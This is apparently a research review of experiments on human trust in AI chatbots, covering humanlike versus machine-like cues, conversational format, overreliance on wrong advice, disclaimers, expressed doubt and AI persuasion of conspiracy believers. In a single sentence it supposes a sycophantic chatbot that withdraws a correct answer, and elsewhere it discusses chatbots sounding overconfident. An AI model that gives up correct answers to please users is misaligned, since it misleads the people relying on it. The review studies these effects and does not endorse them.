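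### Reading about an AI

In the reading experiment, 862 people read a short news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Half read a version about the risks of such systems, and half read a version about progress. The article also described the chatbot as precise and objective to some readers and as empathetic and warm to others, while a third group saw neither description.

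Among people who read about risks, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no description. The humanlike one raised it by 0.28 points, but that increase was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. The paper reports no direct test of the difference between the two descriptions. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.25 points, so the 0.20-point gap could be due to chance.

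The results were different among people who read about progress. The regression implies the following levels of trust, relative to the risk article with no description:

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.43 |
| Humanlike | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Trust was lowest when people read about risks and saw no reassuring description of the chatbot. Adding either description raised trust among people who read about risks, but not among those whose article was already positive. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the cues reassure worried readers and are redundant for everyone else, though they call this interpretation exploratory. If they are right, the machine-like description may work partly by reassuring people, which designers could do in other ways.

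The mediation models fit the idea of two separate routes to trust better. The machine-like description strengthened the machine heuristic, which in turn raised trust by 0.14 points. The humanlike description increased social presence, which in turn raised trust by 0.11 points. Neither description affected trust through the other belief. The mediation models were calculated separately from the regression, so the 0.14 is not a share of the 0.48.

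However, the researchers had told some readers that the chatbot was precise and objective, so a reader who then agreed that machines are accurate and unbiased may have been repeating the article instead of applying a rule of thumb. The same description would presumably also raise trust in a doctor. A technical name or a chip icon would be a better test, because it identifies a machine without praising it.

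### Kai and InfoBot

In the chat experiment, 868 participants first read a positive or negative article about AI and labour shortages. They then questioned a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces, expecting a comprehension question afterwards. Half used Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style. The rest used InfoBot, which had a chip icon and gave concise, factual answers.

Kai produced a stronger parasocial connection, a one-sided sense of relationship with a media figure or system. The difference was 0.54 points among people who had read the negative article and, based on the regression, about 0.41 points among those who had read the positive one.

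After the negative article, Kai's users trusted it 0.15 points less than InfoBot's users trusted InfoBot, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from −0.37 to +0.07, so Kai's design may have lowered trust slightly but is unlikely to have raised it by a meaningful amount. People also found the two chatbots about equally credible and useful. The trust result agrees with the investment experiment by Reani and colleagues and with the trust game, in which humanlike design also had no detectable effect on trust.

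Silva Luna and colleagues argue that Kai's design did affect trust, but in opposite directions that nearly cancelled out. In their mediation model the effects add up like this:

total effect = path through social presence + path through the machine heuristic + direct effect

Kai increased social presence, which in turn raised trust by 0.261 points. The path through the machine heuristic had no detectable effect. If the total effect was zero, the direct effect must have been about −0.26. The researchers describe it as small and negative but do not give its size in the article. The −0.15 from the regression can't be used as the direct effect, because that model also accounts for other factors, such as how the introductory article portrayed AI.

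The direct effect covers everything else about Kai's design that influenced trust. The ratings don't support the explanation the parent might expect, that Kai lost trust because it seemed less accurate and unbiased than InfoBot. That loss should have appeared in the path through the machine heuristic. Users may instead have found Kai's chatty answers less informative, or its warmth out of place in a lesson on neurotechnology. Kai may also have seemed less authentic. In two experiments with healthcare chatbots, empathetic replies seemed warmer, which increased trust, but also less authentic, which offset some of the gain.

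The two opposing effects may also have been smaller than the model suggests. The researchers randomly assigned people to Kai or InfoBot, so the total effect is solid, but they measured social presence without varying it independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the total effect was zero, that Kai raised social presence by 0.9 points, and that each point went with 0.29 points more trust. The indirect effect through social presence would be 0.9 × 0.29, or about 0.26, and the direct effect would be −0.26. If half of the link between presence and trust exists only because people who enjoyed the chat rated everything highly, the true indirect effect would be 0.13 and the direct effect −0.13. If the whole link arose this way, both would be zero.

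Many participants gave uniform answers. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who chose the same response throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three-quarters of the people in each experiment, so they raised the limit to five blocks before analysing the data. Some who gave uniform answers may have answered honestly, since someone who trusts a chatbot can agree with every statement in favour of it. But uniform answers make separate ratings rise and fall together, which can make one belief look like the cause of another.

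### Does the format decide which cue matters?

Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that the format determines how people judge an AI. Readers of an article look for objectivity, whereas people in a conversation look for warmth and responsiveness. If so, a parent who reads about a health chatbot in a newspaper would care most about its precision, but might later like the same chatbot for its manner when talking to it.

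This is plausible, but the researchers tested reading and chatting in separate studies, with different participants and topics, and did not randomly assign people to one or the other. The readers judged a system they had only read about, while the chatters judged one they had just used. The article also used adjectives as cues, whereas the chatbots used names, pictures and style. Silva Luna and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could explain part of the contrast.

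The two experiments also made different comparisons. The reading experiment compared each description with no description, while the chat experiment compared Kai only with InfoBot, because even a minimal chatbot has some name, look or style. Both chatbots were obviously machines, so they may have activated the machine heuristic equally. The heuristic could then have raised trust in both without creating a difference between them. The experiment shows only that a chip icon and terse wording activated the heuristic no more than a human name and a warm tone did.

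Detecting an indirect effect in one study but not in another is also weak evidence that the effects differ. Silva Luna and colleagues warn that their samples were probably too small to detect weak indirect effects, so the chat experiment may have missed one.

People's existing views and experience of AI mattered more than either cue. The researchers combined attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and frequency of use into a measure of AI competence. Each extra point on this measure was associated with 0.76 points more trust among readers and 0.48 among chatters. The association is partly circular, since people who like AI will tend to trust it. But competent users generally responded to the cues as much as everyone else, so experience with chatbots may not protect a parent from the cues' influence.

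### The same answer from a scientist or a chatbot

A better test would vary both the source and the format while keeping the topic the same. A German experiment from February 2024 did this with advice about sunscreen. Its 1,059 participants imagined that a friend was thinking of buying a sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read an exchange about whether such products are safe. The researchers took the exchange from their earlier experiment on disclaimers.

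Half of the participants believed the answers came from a chatbot called ChatAI, and half believed they came from a human scientist. Within each group, some people saw all the text at once under headings, while others watched a chat unfold with typing indicators. The researchers expected people to trust the chatbot more than the scientist because it would seem more objective. They also expected the unfolding chat to seem less objective because it would feel more like talking to a person.

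Both expectations were wrong. On seven-point scales, people rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11, and the credibility of the scientist's information at 5.38 and the chatbot's at 4.96. They also considered the scientist more objective. People found the unfolding chat more objective than the static text, whichever source they thought they were reading, and they also found its source more trustworthy.

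People who saw a source as more objective also tended to trust it more, in line with the machine heuristic. But they rated the human scientist as more objective than the machine. The standardised coefficients, which make links between different measures comparable, were 0.18 from source to objectivity and 0.85 from objectivity to trustworthiness. Their product, 0.15, is about three-fifths of the total link of 0.25 between source and trustworthiness. People apparently valued objectivity without assuming that a machine has more of it.

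The link of 0.85 is so strong that the two questionnaires may have measured much the same impression. Someone who thinks well of Professor Schmidt, the scientist in the experiment, is likely to tick both "objective" and "honest". Comparing the chatbot with a professor also set a high standard. Hou and Jung's experiments suggest that people who prefer an expert to a machine might still prefer the machine to a less qualified person. The parent might think a chatbot more objective than a sunscreen salesperson, but not more objective than a professor.

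The unfolding chat made both ChatAI and the scientist seem more objective. This counts against a simple trade-off between the two cues, in which conversation would make ChatAI seem more like a person and therefore less objective. The researchers suggest that a quick reply leaves less time to invent something misleading. Typing indicators are also a familiar part of using ChatGPT, so some people may have seen them as a machine-like cue, though that would not easily explain why they also made the scientist seem more objective.

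Participants watched these chats without typing anything, and the subject mattered little to most of them. The headings in the static version may also have affected the ratings. Even so, the experiment shows that a source can seem more conversational and more objective at the same time.

### When the answer contains mistakes

Everything people read about nanoparticles was correct, so trusting it did no harm. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether presentation also affects whether people believe incorrect information. In two experiments, 1,222 people received the same information as an online encyclopedia entry, an answer typed out by a chatbot, or a voice assistant's reply.

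The researchers added errors to half the answers. One answer correctly advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises, but said the noise would stop the wolf from noticing them. Careful readers could spot such a contradiction without knowing anything about wolves.

People were worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones when they listened to the voice assistant than when they read the encyclopedia. They were also worse with the typed chatbot than with the encyclopedia, but that difference was significant only in the second experiment. Removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia did not change the results, so the effect did not depend on those brands' reputations.

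When Anderl and colleagues asked directly about trust, participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, but they found the information itself more credible when it came from a conversational system. A parent could therefore sincerely say that Wikipedia is more reliable and still be slower to notice a mistake in a chatbot's answer.

The explanation again involves opposing paths. Participants felt more social presence with the two conversational systems, and those who felt more of it found the information more credible. But the conversational systems were harder to follow on average, mainly because of the voice assistant, and difficulty following them was associated with lower credibility. As in the experiment with Kai, the researchers measured these steps but did not manipulate them.

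The machine heuristic could also explain why people believed the conversational systems, since the chatbot and voice assistant were machines and people write encyclopedias. A conversation between humans helps to separate these explanations. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health claims. One of the false claims was that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants saw them in an article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5:

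| Format | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no significant difference to how credible people found the true claims. They found the false claims more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, and most credible in a forum. This suggests that the conversational form weakened people's judgement, since a general faith in machines cannot explain why they believed the forum most.

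The forum had another advantage because the username suggested that the user was a health expert. The article included a photograph and sharing buttons, which may have reminded readers of dubious stories on social media. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also tested only four claims, mainly on students. Their results support the conversational explanation but can't show which part of a conversation is responsible.

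### Looks and responsiveness

In *Humanizing chatbots* (2019), Eun Go and Sundar asked 141 people to choose a digital camera with help from an online shop's chat agent. The researchers separately varied whether the agent called itself a chatbot or a person, whether it had a humanlike picture or just a speech bubble, and how responsive it was. The more responsive agent repeated part of the customer's message before answering.

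Responsiveness compensated for a plain appearance. According to Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown*, people were pleasantly surprised when a plain-looking agent responded well, but disappointed when a humanlike one did not. Telling customers that the agent was human also raised their expectations. A humanlike face may therefore work partly by raising expectations of the conversation, which the chatbot then has to meet.

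This is limited evidence about present-day chatbots. A person wrote all the replies, and each combination of cues had only about 18 participants. Responsiveness was also rarer in 2019, and almost any current chatbot refers back to what its user has just written. If the parent's chatbot does this whether it is called Kai or InfoBot, changing its name and picture may have little further effect.

Go and Sundar's finding suggests that cues should match, and a 2023 experiment by Huang and Ki supports this. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that people trusted a humanlike healthcare chatbot more when it talked warmly than when it emphasised competence. The reverse was true for a machine-like chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that trust dropped in Japan when a humanlike chatbot had a factual manner, which fits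 the same pattern.

The investment experiment supports matching cues only for how human a chatbot seems. Reani and colleagues found that a chatbot with a human name and photograph but a procedural style scored 0.65 points lower for humanlikeness than one with all three humanlike features, and no higher than the fully machine-like version. But no combination of cues significantly changed trust, so people may find a mismatched chatbot odd without trusting it less.

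### Which cue matters in which interface

Voice is the hardest interface to assess. Cohn and colleagues found that speech makes answers seem more accurate, and Anderl's participants noticed fewer mistakes when listening. But Abramson and colleagues describe two healthcare studies, with an average of only 18 participants, in which people trusted text more than speech because it was easier to process. These results may conflict less than they seem, since people can prefer text and still miss errors in speech because they cannot reread it.

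Most of this research relies on what people report about themselves. Of the 33 recent studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured trust only with questionnaires. In the table, "strong" evidence comes from several large studies that agree, "moderate" evidence from one large study or a few studies that share weaknesses, and "weak" evidence from small or conflicting studies.

| Interface | Leading cue | Strength of evidence |
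|---|---|---|
| Text with a source label | The expertise of the human alternative | Strong that a machine usually loses to a professional, though few participants used the system they judged |
| News article about an AI | Machine-like description | Moderate for articles about risks; Silva Luna and colleagues found no benefit in positive articles |
| Chat that people only watch or read | Conversational presentation | Moderate that it makes answers more credible, especially false ones; layout and source often changed too |
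| Live text chat: closeness | Humanlike name, picture and tone together | Moderate, mainly from the comparison of Kai and InfoBot |
| Live text chat: trust | Apparent competence | Weak for competence, which one small study tested; strong that humanlike design adds little, as three large experiments found |
| Voice | Speech itself | Moderate that it makes answers more credible; weak and conflicting on whether people trust the system more |

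## Experiments on taking advice and following errors

Advice experiments measure what people do with an AI's answer, whereas experiments on labels and humanlike design mostly measure people's opinions of an AI or its answers. The difference matters because a false answer about sunscreen can harm the baby only if the parent acts on it. In the usual advice experiment, people answer a question, see an AI's answer and decide whether to change their own.

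### Measuring reliance

When the answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's answer divided by the difference between the advice and the first answer. Suppose someone guesses that Poland has 50 million people, reads in a chatbot's reply that it has 38 million, and settles on 41 million. The weight is (41 − 50) ÷ (38 − 50), or 0.75. If the chatbot had wrongly given 62 million and the person had settled on 59 million, the weight would still be 0.75, from (59 − 50) ÷ (62 − 50), even though the advice would have made the answer worse. The formula doesn't work when the advice matches the first answer, because it then divides by zero.

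Many questions have only two possible answers, so nobody can move part of the way. For these, researchers use the switch rate:

switch rate = answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that disagreed with it

Someone who disagrees with a chatbot on eight questions and gives in on six has a switch rate of 0.75.

Some experiments don't ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, and only count how often their final answers match it. This overstates reliance, because people would have given some of those answers anyway. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked people difficult medical questions. Participants who saw an AI's answers agreed with them 80.9 percent of the time, but participants who didn't see them gave the same answers 58.4 percent of the time.

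Overreliance concerns only the cases where the advice is wrong:

overreliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ wrong advice given

The overreliance rate can rise while the harm falls. Suppose a chatbot gets 40 out of 100 answers wrong and its users follow 20 of those. A better version gets only 10 wrong, but its users have learned to trust it and follow 8. The overreliance rate has risen from 50 to 80 percent, even though users follow fewer errors. The errors that remain in a good system may also be harder to spot, which would push the rate up further.

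Rates from the laboratory are therefore a poor guide to how often people follow errors in daily life. Kim and colleagues, for instance, chose questions so that their AI was wrong on exactly half of them. This gave them enough errors to study, but on yes-or-no questions an AI with that error rate does no better than chance.

### Seeming intelligent and seeming to feel

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined how crediting a chatbot with intelligence or feelings relates to taking its advice. In July and August 2024, 410 US adults answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. It was right 62.48 percent of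 the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' first answers (62.70 percent).

The advice conflicted with the first answer on 38.57 percent of the questions, and participants switched on 58.30 percent of those. That makes about nine switches each, yet accuracy barely moved, from 62.70 to 63.08 percent. These averages imply roughly the following pattern for each participant, assuming that nobody abandoned an answer that the advice supported:

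| First answer and advice | Questions out of 40 | Switches | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 17.3 | 0 | – |
| Both wrong | 7.2 | 0 | – |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 7.7 | 4.6 | 60% |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 7.8 | 4.4 | 57% |

Participants switched their answers to match wrong advice almost as often as right advice, so switching introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. The overreliance rate depends on which of the two common definitions we use. It is 57 percent among answers that started out right. If we count every wrong final answer that matched wrong advice, it rises to about 78 percent, because that count includes questions participants would have got wrong anyway.

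Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. Half concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and half experience, such as happiness and fear. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. In a regression predicting the switch rate, the coefficient for intelligence was 0.31, so a rating ten points higher was associated with a switch rate about three percentage points higher. The coefficient for experience was −1.04, so participants who rated ChatGPT higher on experience tended to take less of its advice.

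The second coefficient is larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. Its confidence interval runs from −2.04 to −0.04, so the true value could be close to zero. In the regression, the effect of one rating can also depend on the other. Unless the researchers centred the ratings first, −1.04 applies only to someone who sees almost no intelligence in ChatGPT. For someone with the average intelligence rating, the coefficient would shrink to about −0.45 (−1.04 + 0.01 × 59). Colombatto and colleagues call the relationship weakly negative.

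In answer to a separate question, 57 percent of participants allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. People who rated this possibility higher reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general (r = 0.25), but they did not take more of it (r = −0.10). The researchers used a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data. They found the results about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation between these ratings and taking advice than if there was a positive one. Researchers who had used only a questionnaire about general trust might have concluded that belief in AI consciousness makes people more likely to follow an AI's advice.

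Questionnaires can still be useful if they ask about the task at hand. Trust in ChatGPT's advice on this quiz had a correlation of 0.58 with switching, while trust in its advice in general had a correlation of 0.41.

All these results are correlations, so they don't show that making a chatbot seem more intelligent would make people follow it more. Someone who likes AI may both rate it as intelligent and take its advice. The results also come from a factual quiz with no penalty for wrong answers. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

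An experiment with greetings provides better evidence about cause and effect. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents, one of which began half of its replies with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" Players saw how confident the agent sounded but not its answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or choose to look up the answer later for no points. The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33 percent but reliance by only 1.7 percent. Similarly, humanlike design had no detectable effect on how many points people sent in the trust game.

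Perceived competence predicted reliance better than perceived warmth or humanlikeness did. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on an AI about 10 percent more for questions that involved calculation. This fits the machine heuristic, because people have long expected machines to be good at calculation.

### Trust after a mistake

If people treat a humanlike chatbot as a person, they might forgive its mistakes as they would a person's. The best-known evidence for this predates chatbots based on large language models. In *Almost human*, De Visser and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually made it less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, especially under greater uncertainty. The differences largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust in humanlike ways, such as by apologizing.

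Later experiments have not supported this. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, repeated the test with 60 people who guessed the meanings of foreign words. Their advisers were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and the reliability of the advice fell from 100 percent to zero. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but the researchers found little evidence that it was resilient with any of them.

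George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* describes a 2026 experiment, by a team that included de Visser, that found the opposite of the original result. Fifty men talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot that spoke the same words while either staying still or making eye contact, nodding and gesturing. Later the robot began to interrupt, drift off topic and reason illogically. The men's trust fell faster and further when the robot was expressive.

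These were mostly social blunders, and an interruption may seem ruder from a robot that has been nodding along, so the result may not apply to a polite chatbot that gets an age limit wrong. It does show that treating a machine socially does not have to mean forgiving it, since people also resent other people who behave badly.

An AI's mistakes can also be humanlike. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, studied this with simulated decision aids that were not chatbots and had no personality. People judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet their date again. The researchers compared equally accurate aids that made different mistakes. One kind was wrong only on cases that most people also found difficult, while another was wrong only on cases that most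 people got right.

Participants first worked through 25 cases with feedback, so they could learn what each aid got wrong. Across the whole experiment, they were more likely to accept contrary advice from the aid with humanlike errors, but the other aid changed more of their answers because it disagreed with them more often:

| Aid's errors | Cases where it disagreed | Switch rate | Share of all answers changed |
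|---|---|---|---|
| Like people's | 25.6% | 43% | 11.1% |
| Unlike people's | 56.8% | 26% | 15.0% |

People switched more often when the aid's errors were humanlike, whether its advice was good or bad, so humanlike errors did not help them tell the two apart. Unhumanlike errors probably put people off because they are more obvious. An aid that mistakes a pensioner for a teenager looks incompetent, even if it does better than people on difficult cases. A parent who has seen a chatbot fail a simple sum might ignore its correct advice about sunscreen.

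Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that people switched about 18 percentage points more often for aids that were 84 percent accurate than for less accurate ones. This supports the assumption that people follow a more accurate system more readily, which can raise the overreliance rate even as the system makes fewer errors.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested how trust recovers after a friendly chatbot makes a mistake. Their 120 participants made small talk with Drew, a chatbot that used GPT-4o and claimed to love Italian food. Drew then told them a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, either Drew, a web page or another chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

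All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by a similar amount, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. But people rated the correction's trustworthiness at 5.59 when it came from Drew, 4.79 when it came from Dr. Kerry and 4.76 when it came from the web page. Some people corrected by Dr. Kerry or the web page saw Drew's friendliness as a reason to distrust it. One thought that Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant", and another suspected that the friendliness was meant to cover up a lie.

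Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility. However, they measured trustworthiness only at the end and had no group that saw no error, so self-correction may have limited the damage without preventing it. They also didn't test a less friendly chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether warmth increases or reduces the harm a mistake does to trust. Every correction was also accurate, and a sycophantic chatbot that withdrew a correct answer might seem just as honest.

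### Disclaimers and expressions of doubt

One way to reduce overreliance is to weaken the belief behind it. A disclaimer about unreliable data targets the machine heuristic by giving users a reason to doubt that the machine is accurate and unbiased.

The researchers who compared ChatAI with a human scientist had tested such a disclaimer in an earlier study of 508 German adults in October 2023. Everyone read a chat in which ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a notice that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

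The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found ChatAI or how credible its answers seemed. It made ChatAI seem slightly less objective, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful difference. People's general attitude to chatbots was much more closely related to all three ratings.

Many participants may have ignored the notice, since 55 percent failed a question that checked whether they remembered being told about ChatAI's data sources. But excluding those who failed did not change the results, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation. The notice was also very general and did not indicate which statement might be wrong. The study did not measure overreliance, because everything in the chat was correct and participants only rated it.

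A chatbot can instead express doubt about a particular answer. Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people in the United States, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any other sources. One group saw an AI's answers without expressions of doubt. In two other groups, half of the AI's answers began with doubt, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). A fourth group had no AI.

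| Group | Final answers that matched the AI's | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy, compared with no doubt. The AI was wrong on half of the questions, so we can roughly estimate that people's answers matched its wrong ones about two-thirds of the time when it expressed no doubt, three-fifths with impersonal doubt and half with first-person doubt. People without the AI made the same mistakes about a third of the time.

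The researchers had assigned the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It probably helped by encouraging people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 percent of the others.

The two forms of doubt did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the word "I" may not have mattered. Within each group, impersonal doubt lowered agreement more, from 84.7 percent on the confident answers to 70.9 percent on the doubtful ones, compared with a drop from 79.5 to 73.4 percent for first-person doubt. "I'm not sure" also did not make the AI seem more human, since its average rating for humanlikeness was about 3 out of 5 with either form of doubt or none. Doubt therefore seems to work by making an answer look less reliable, which counteracts the machine heuristic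 more than it counteracts any feeling of closeness.

First-person expressions of doubt also have a drawback for companies, because people who saw them were less willing to use the system. Even this group was no more accurate than people without the AI, though the AI was wrong half the time and so could offer little help.

Small changes in an AI's wording can greatly change how much people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an experiment in which people relied on an AI 4 percent of the time when it wrote "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64 percent for "I believe it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also take a plain statement as confident, so a chatbot can encourage overreliance without claiming to be certain.

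The effect of a phrase can also depend on how confident the speaker usually sounds. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied less on a moderately confident phrase from an agent that usually sounded certain than on the same phrase from one that usually sounded unsure. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. Some doubt may make a chatbot seem honest about its limits, so designers can't assume that every hedge will make users more cautious.

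Other additions help users judge an answer for themselves, whatever their reason for trusting it. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested several of these with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A link to the FDA's order could therefore help the parent more than a persuasive paragraph about why the cream is safe.

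### Making answers less humanlike

Removing humanlike wording targets the other reason for trust, the feeling of dealing with a person. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, asked 350 people in the United States to rewrite language models' answers to sound less human. The researchers identified 28 types of change from these edits and earlier research. Participants removed "I", greetings, apologies, sympathy, opinions and questions about the user. One change replaced "I'm ready!" with "Prepared for input."

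Some of these edits could work against other remedies. Participants often saw uncertainty as humanlike, because it suggested that the system was thinking, so they deleted words such as "maybe". But expressions of doubt made people more accurate in the medical experiment. In other cases participants added doubt, mainly to stop a subjective claim from sounding like the AI's own opinion. A company that wants to reduce overreliance would need to distinguish between these uses of doubt and keep any doubt that reflects a real risk of error.

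Participants also made answers more formal and neutral. This might reduce affective trust but strengthen the machine heuristic, since a parent who no longer sees the system as a sympathetic companion may see it as an impartial expert. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the edits change how often people follow wrong advice. They found that only five of the eleven earlier papers proposing such changes had tested whether those changes make a system seem less human.

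The greeting experiment suggests that removing friendly phrases alone would have little effect on reliance. Abramson and colleagues describe another experiment in which presenting an AI as more human affected whether people accepted its advice only when the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed. If the parent's chatbot wrongly approves the cream for a four-month-old, deleting "I know how worrying these things are" would probably not stop the parent from using the cream. Adding "I'm not sure this applies before six months" might at least lead the parent to check.

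## Experiments on persuasion and flattery

People easily give up an answer in a population quiz because few care much about it. Persuasion concerns opinions people already hold and may want to defend. Researchers usually measure it by asking how strongly someone holds an opinion before and after a message or conversation. If people change their minds because they trust the source, a chatbot should persuade more when it seems impartial or when it seems like a person, depending on which of these makes people trust it.

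### Arguing with believers in conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it, responding to each person's reasons. According to Nieman Lab, belief fell by 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. The Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* adds that a fact-check of a sample of the AI's arguments found 99 percent of them true.

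Both reasons for trusting a chatbot could explain this, because GPT-4 Turbo may have seemed impartial as well as patient.

In *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers tried eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. Belief still fell when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when it gave them facts without otherwise trying to persuade them. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence. Counterevidence therefore seems essential, but an AI always presented it, so people might have rejected the same facts from a human.

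Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested that possibility with 955 people. GPT-4o argued with all of them, but the researchers told some they were talking to an AI tool and others they were talking to an expert. They also independently varied whether the model wrote in a neutral style or as a person would chat. Of the participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory, and the other 449 discussed a belief that most experts reject but that involves no secret plot, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

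Belief fell in every combination of label, style and type of belief. On a 100-point scale, the average drop was 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference, separately or together.

The researchers also compared a statistical model that included the label, the style and all their interactions with one that left them out. The data favoured the simpler model by a factor of about 518,000, but that figure combines the evidence against six possible effects. If each contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be about 9 to 1, because 9 multiplied by itself six times is about 531,000. That is good evidence that the label had no effect, but much weaker than the combined figure.

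The label "expert" only implied that the partner was human. In their closing comments, 45 percent of the people who saw this label clearly described their partner as human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the arguments themselves persuaded people and that neither cue was necessary. But the label changed both whether the partner seemed human and whether it seemed to be an expert, so the "expert" may have seemed less impartial but more authoritative, with the two effects offsetting each other. The experiment cannot separate them because no partner was labeled an expert AI or an ordinary person.

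*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes a similar experiment with a different result. Its 554 participants in the US and UK had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and the researchers expected them to be more open to a machine because it would seem neutral. Belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among participants who thought they were debating an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a human. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the human. In the researchers' mediation model, this difference in perceived neutrality accounts for 3.9 of the 5.9 points between the two groups.

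The supposed humans were a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, so expertise cannot explain why the human label helped here. People may care more about the source when the subject is their health, or they may have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment.

One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted their partner was human, so those who remained under the human label may have been unusually trusting. The model also wrote in a blunt, humanlike style under both labels, which may have seemed odd for an AI.

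### Labels on political arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants read that the author was an "expert AI model" or a "policy expert", or saw no label.

The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Those with the AI label persuaded people 1.04 points less than those with the human label, but the confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so the difference could be due to chance. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points). When the researchers left out people who had not believed the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, still not quite significant. Older participants,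 however, responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

An AI label often lowers credibility ratings slightly, as the experiments on news and health advice found, but here it barely changed people's views. Ratings of an argument's persuasiveness may also differ from how much it persuades, since readers can think poorly of its author and still come to agree with it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated identical arguments as less persuasive under an AI label, especially when the alternative was a human expert.

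Some studies find that labelling a message as AI-written affects how persuasive it is. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. An older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people. It found that AI and human sources were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions.

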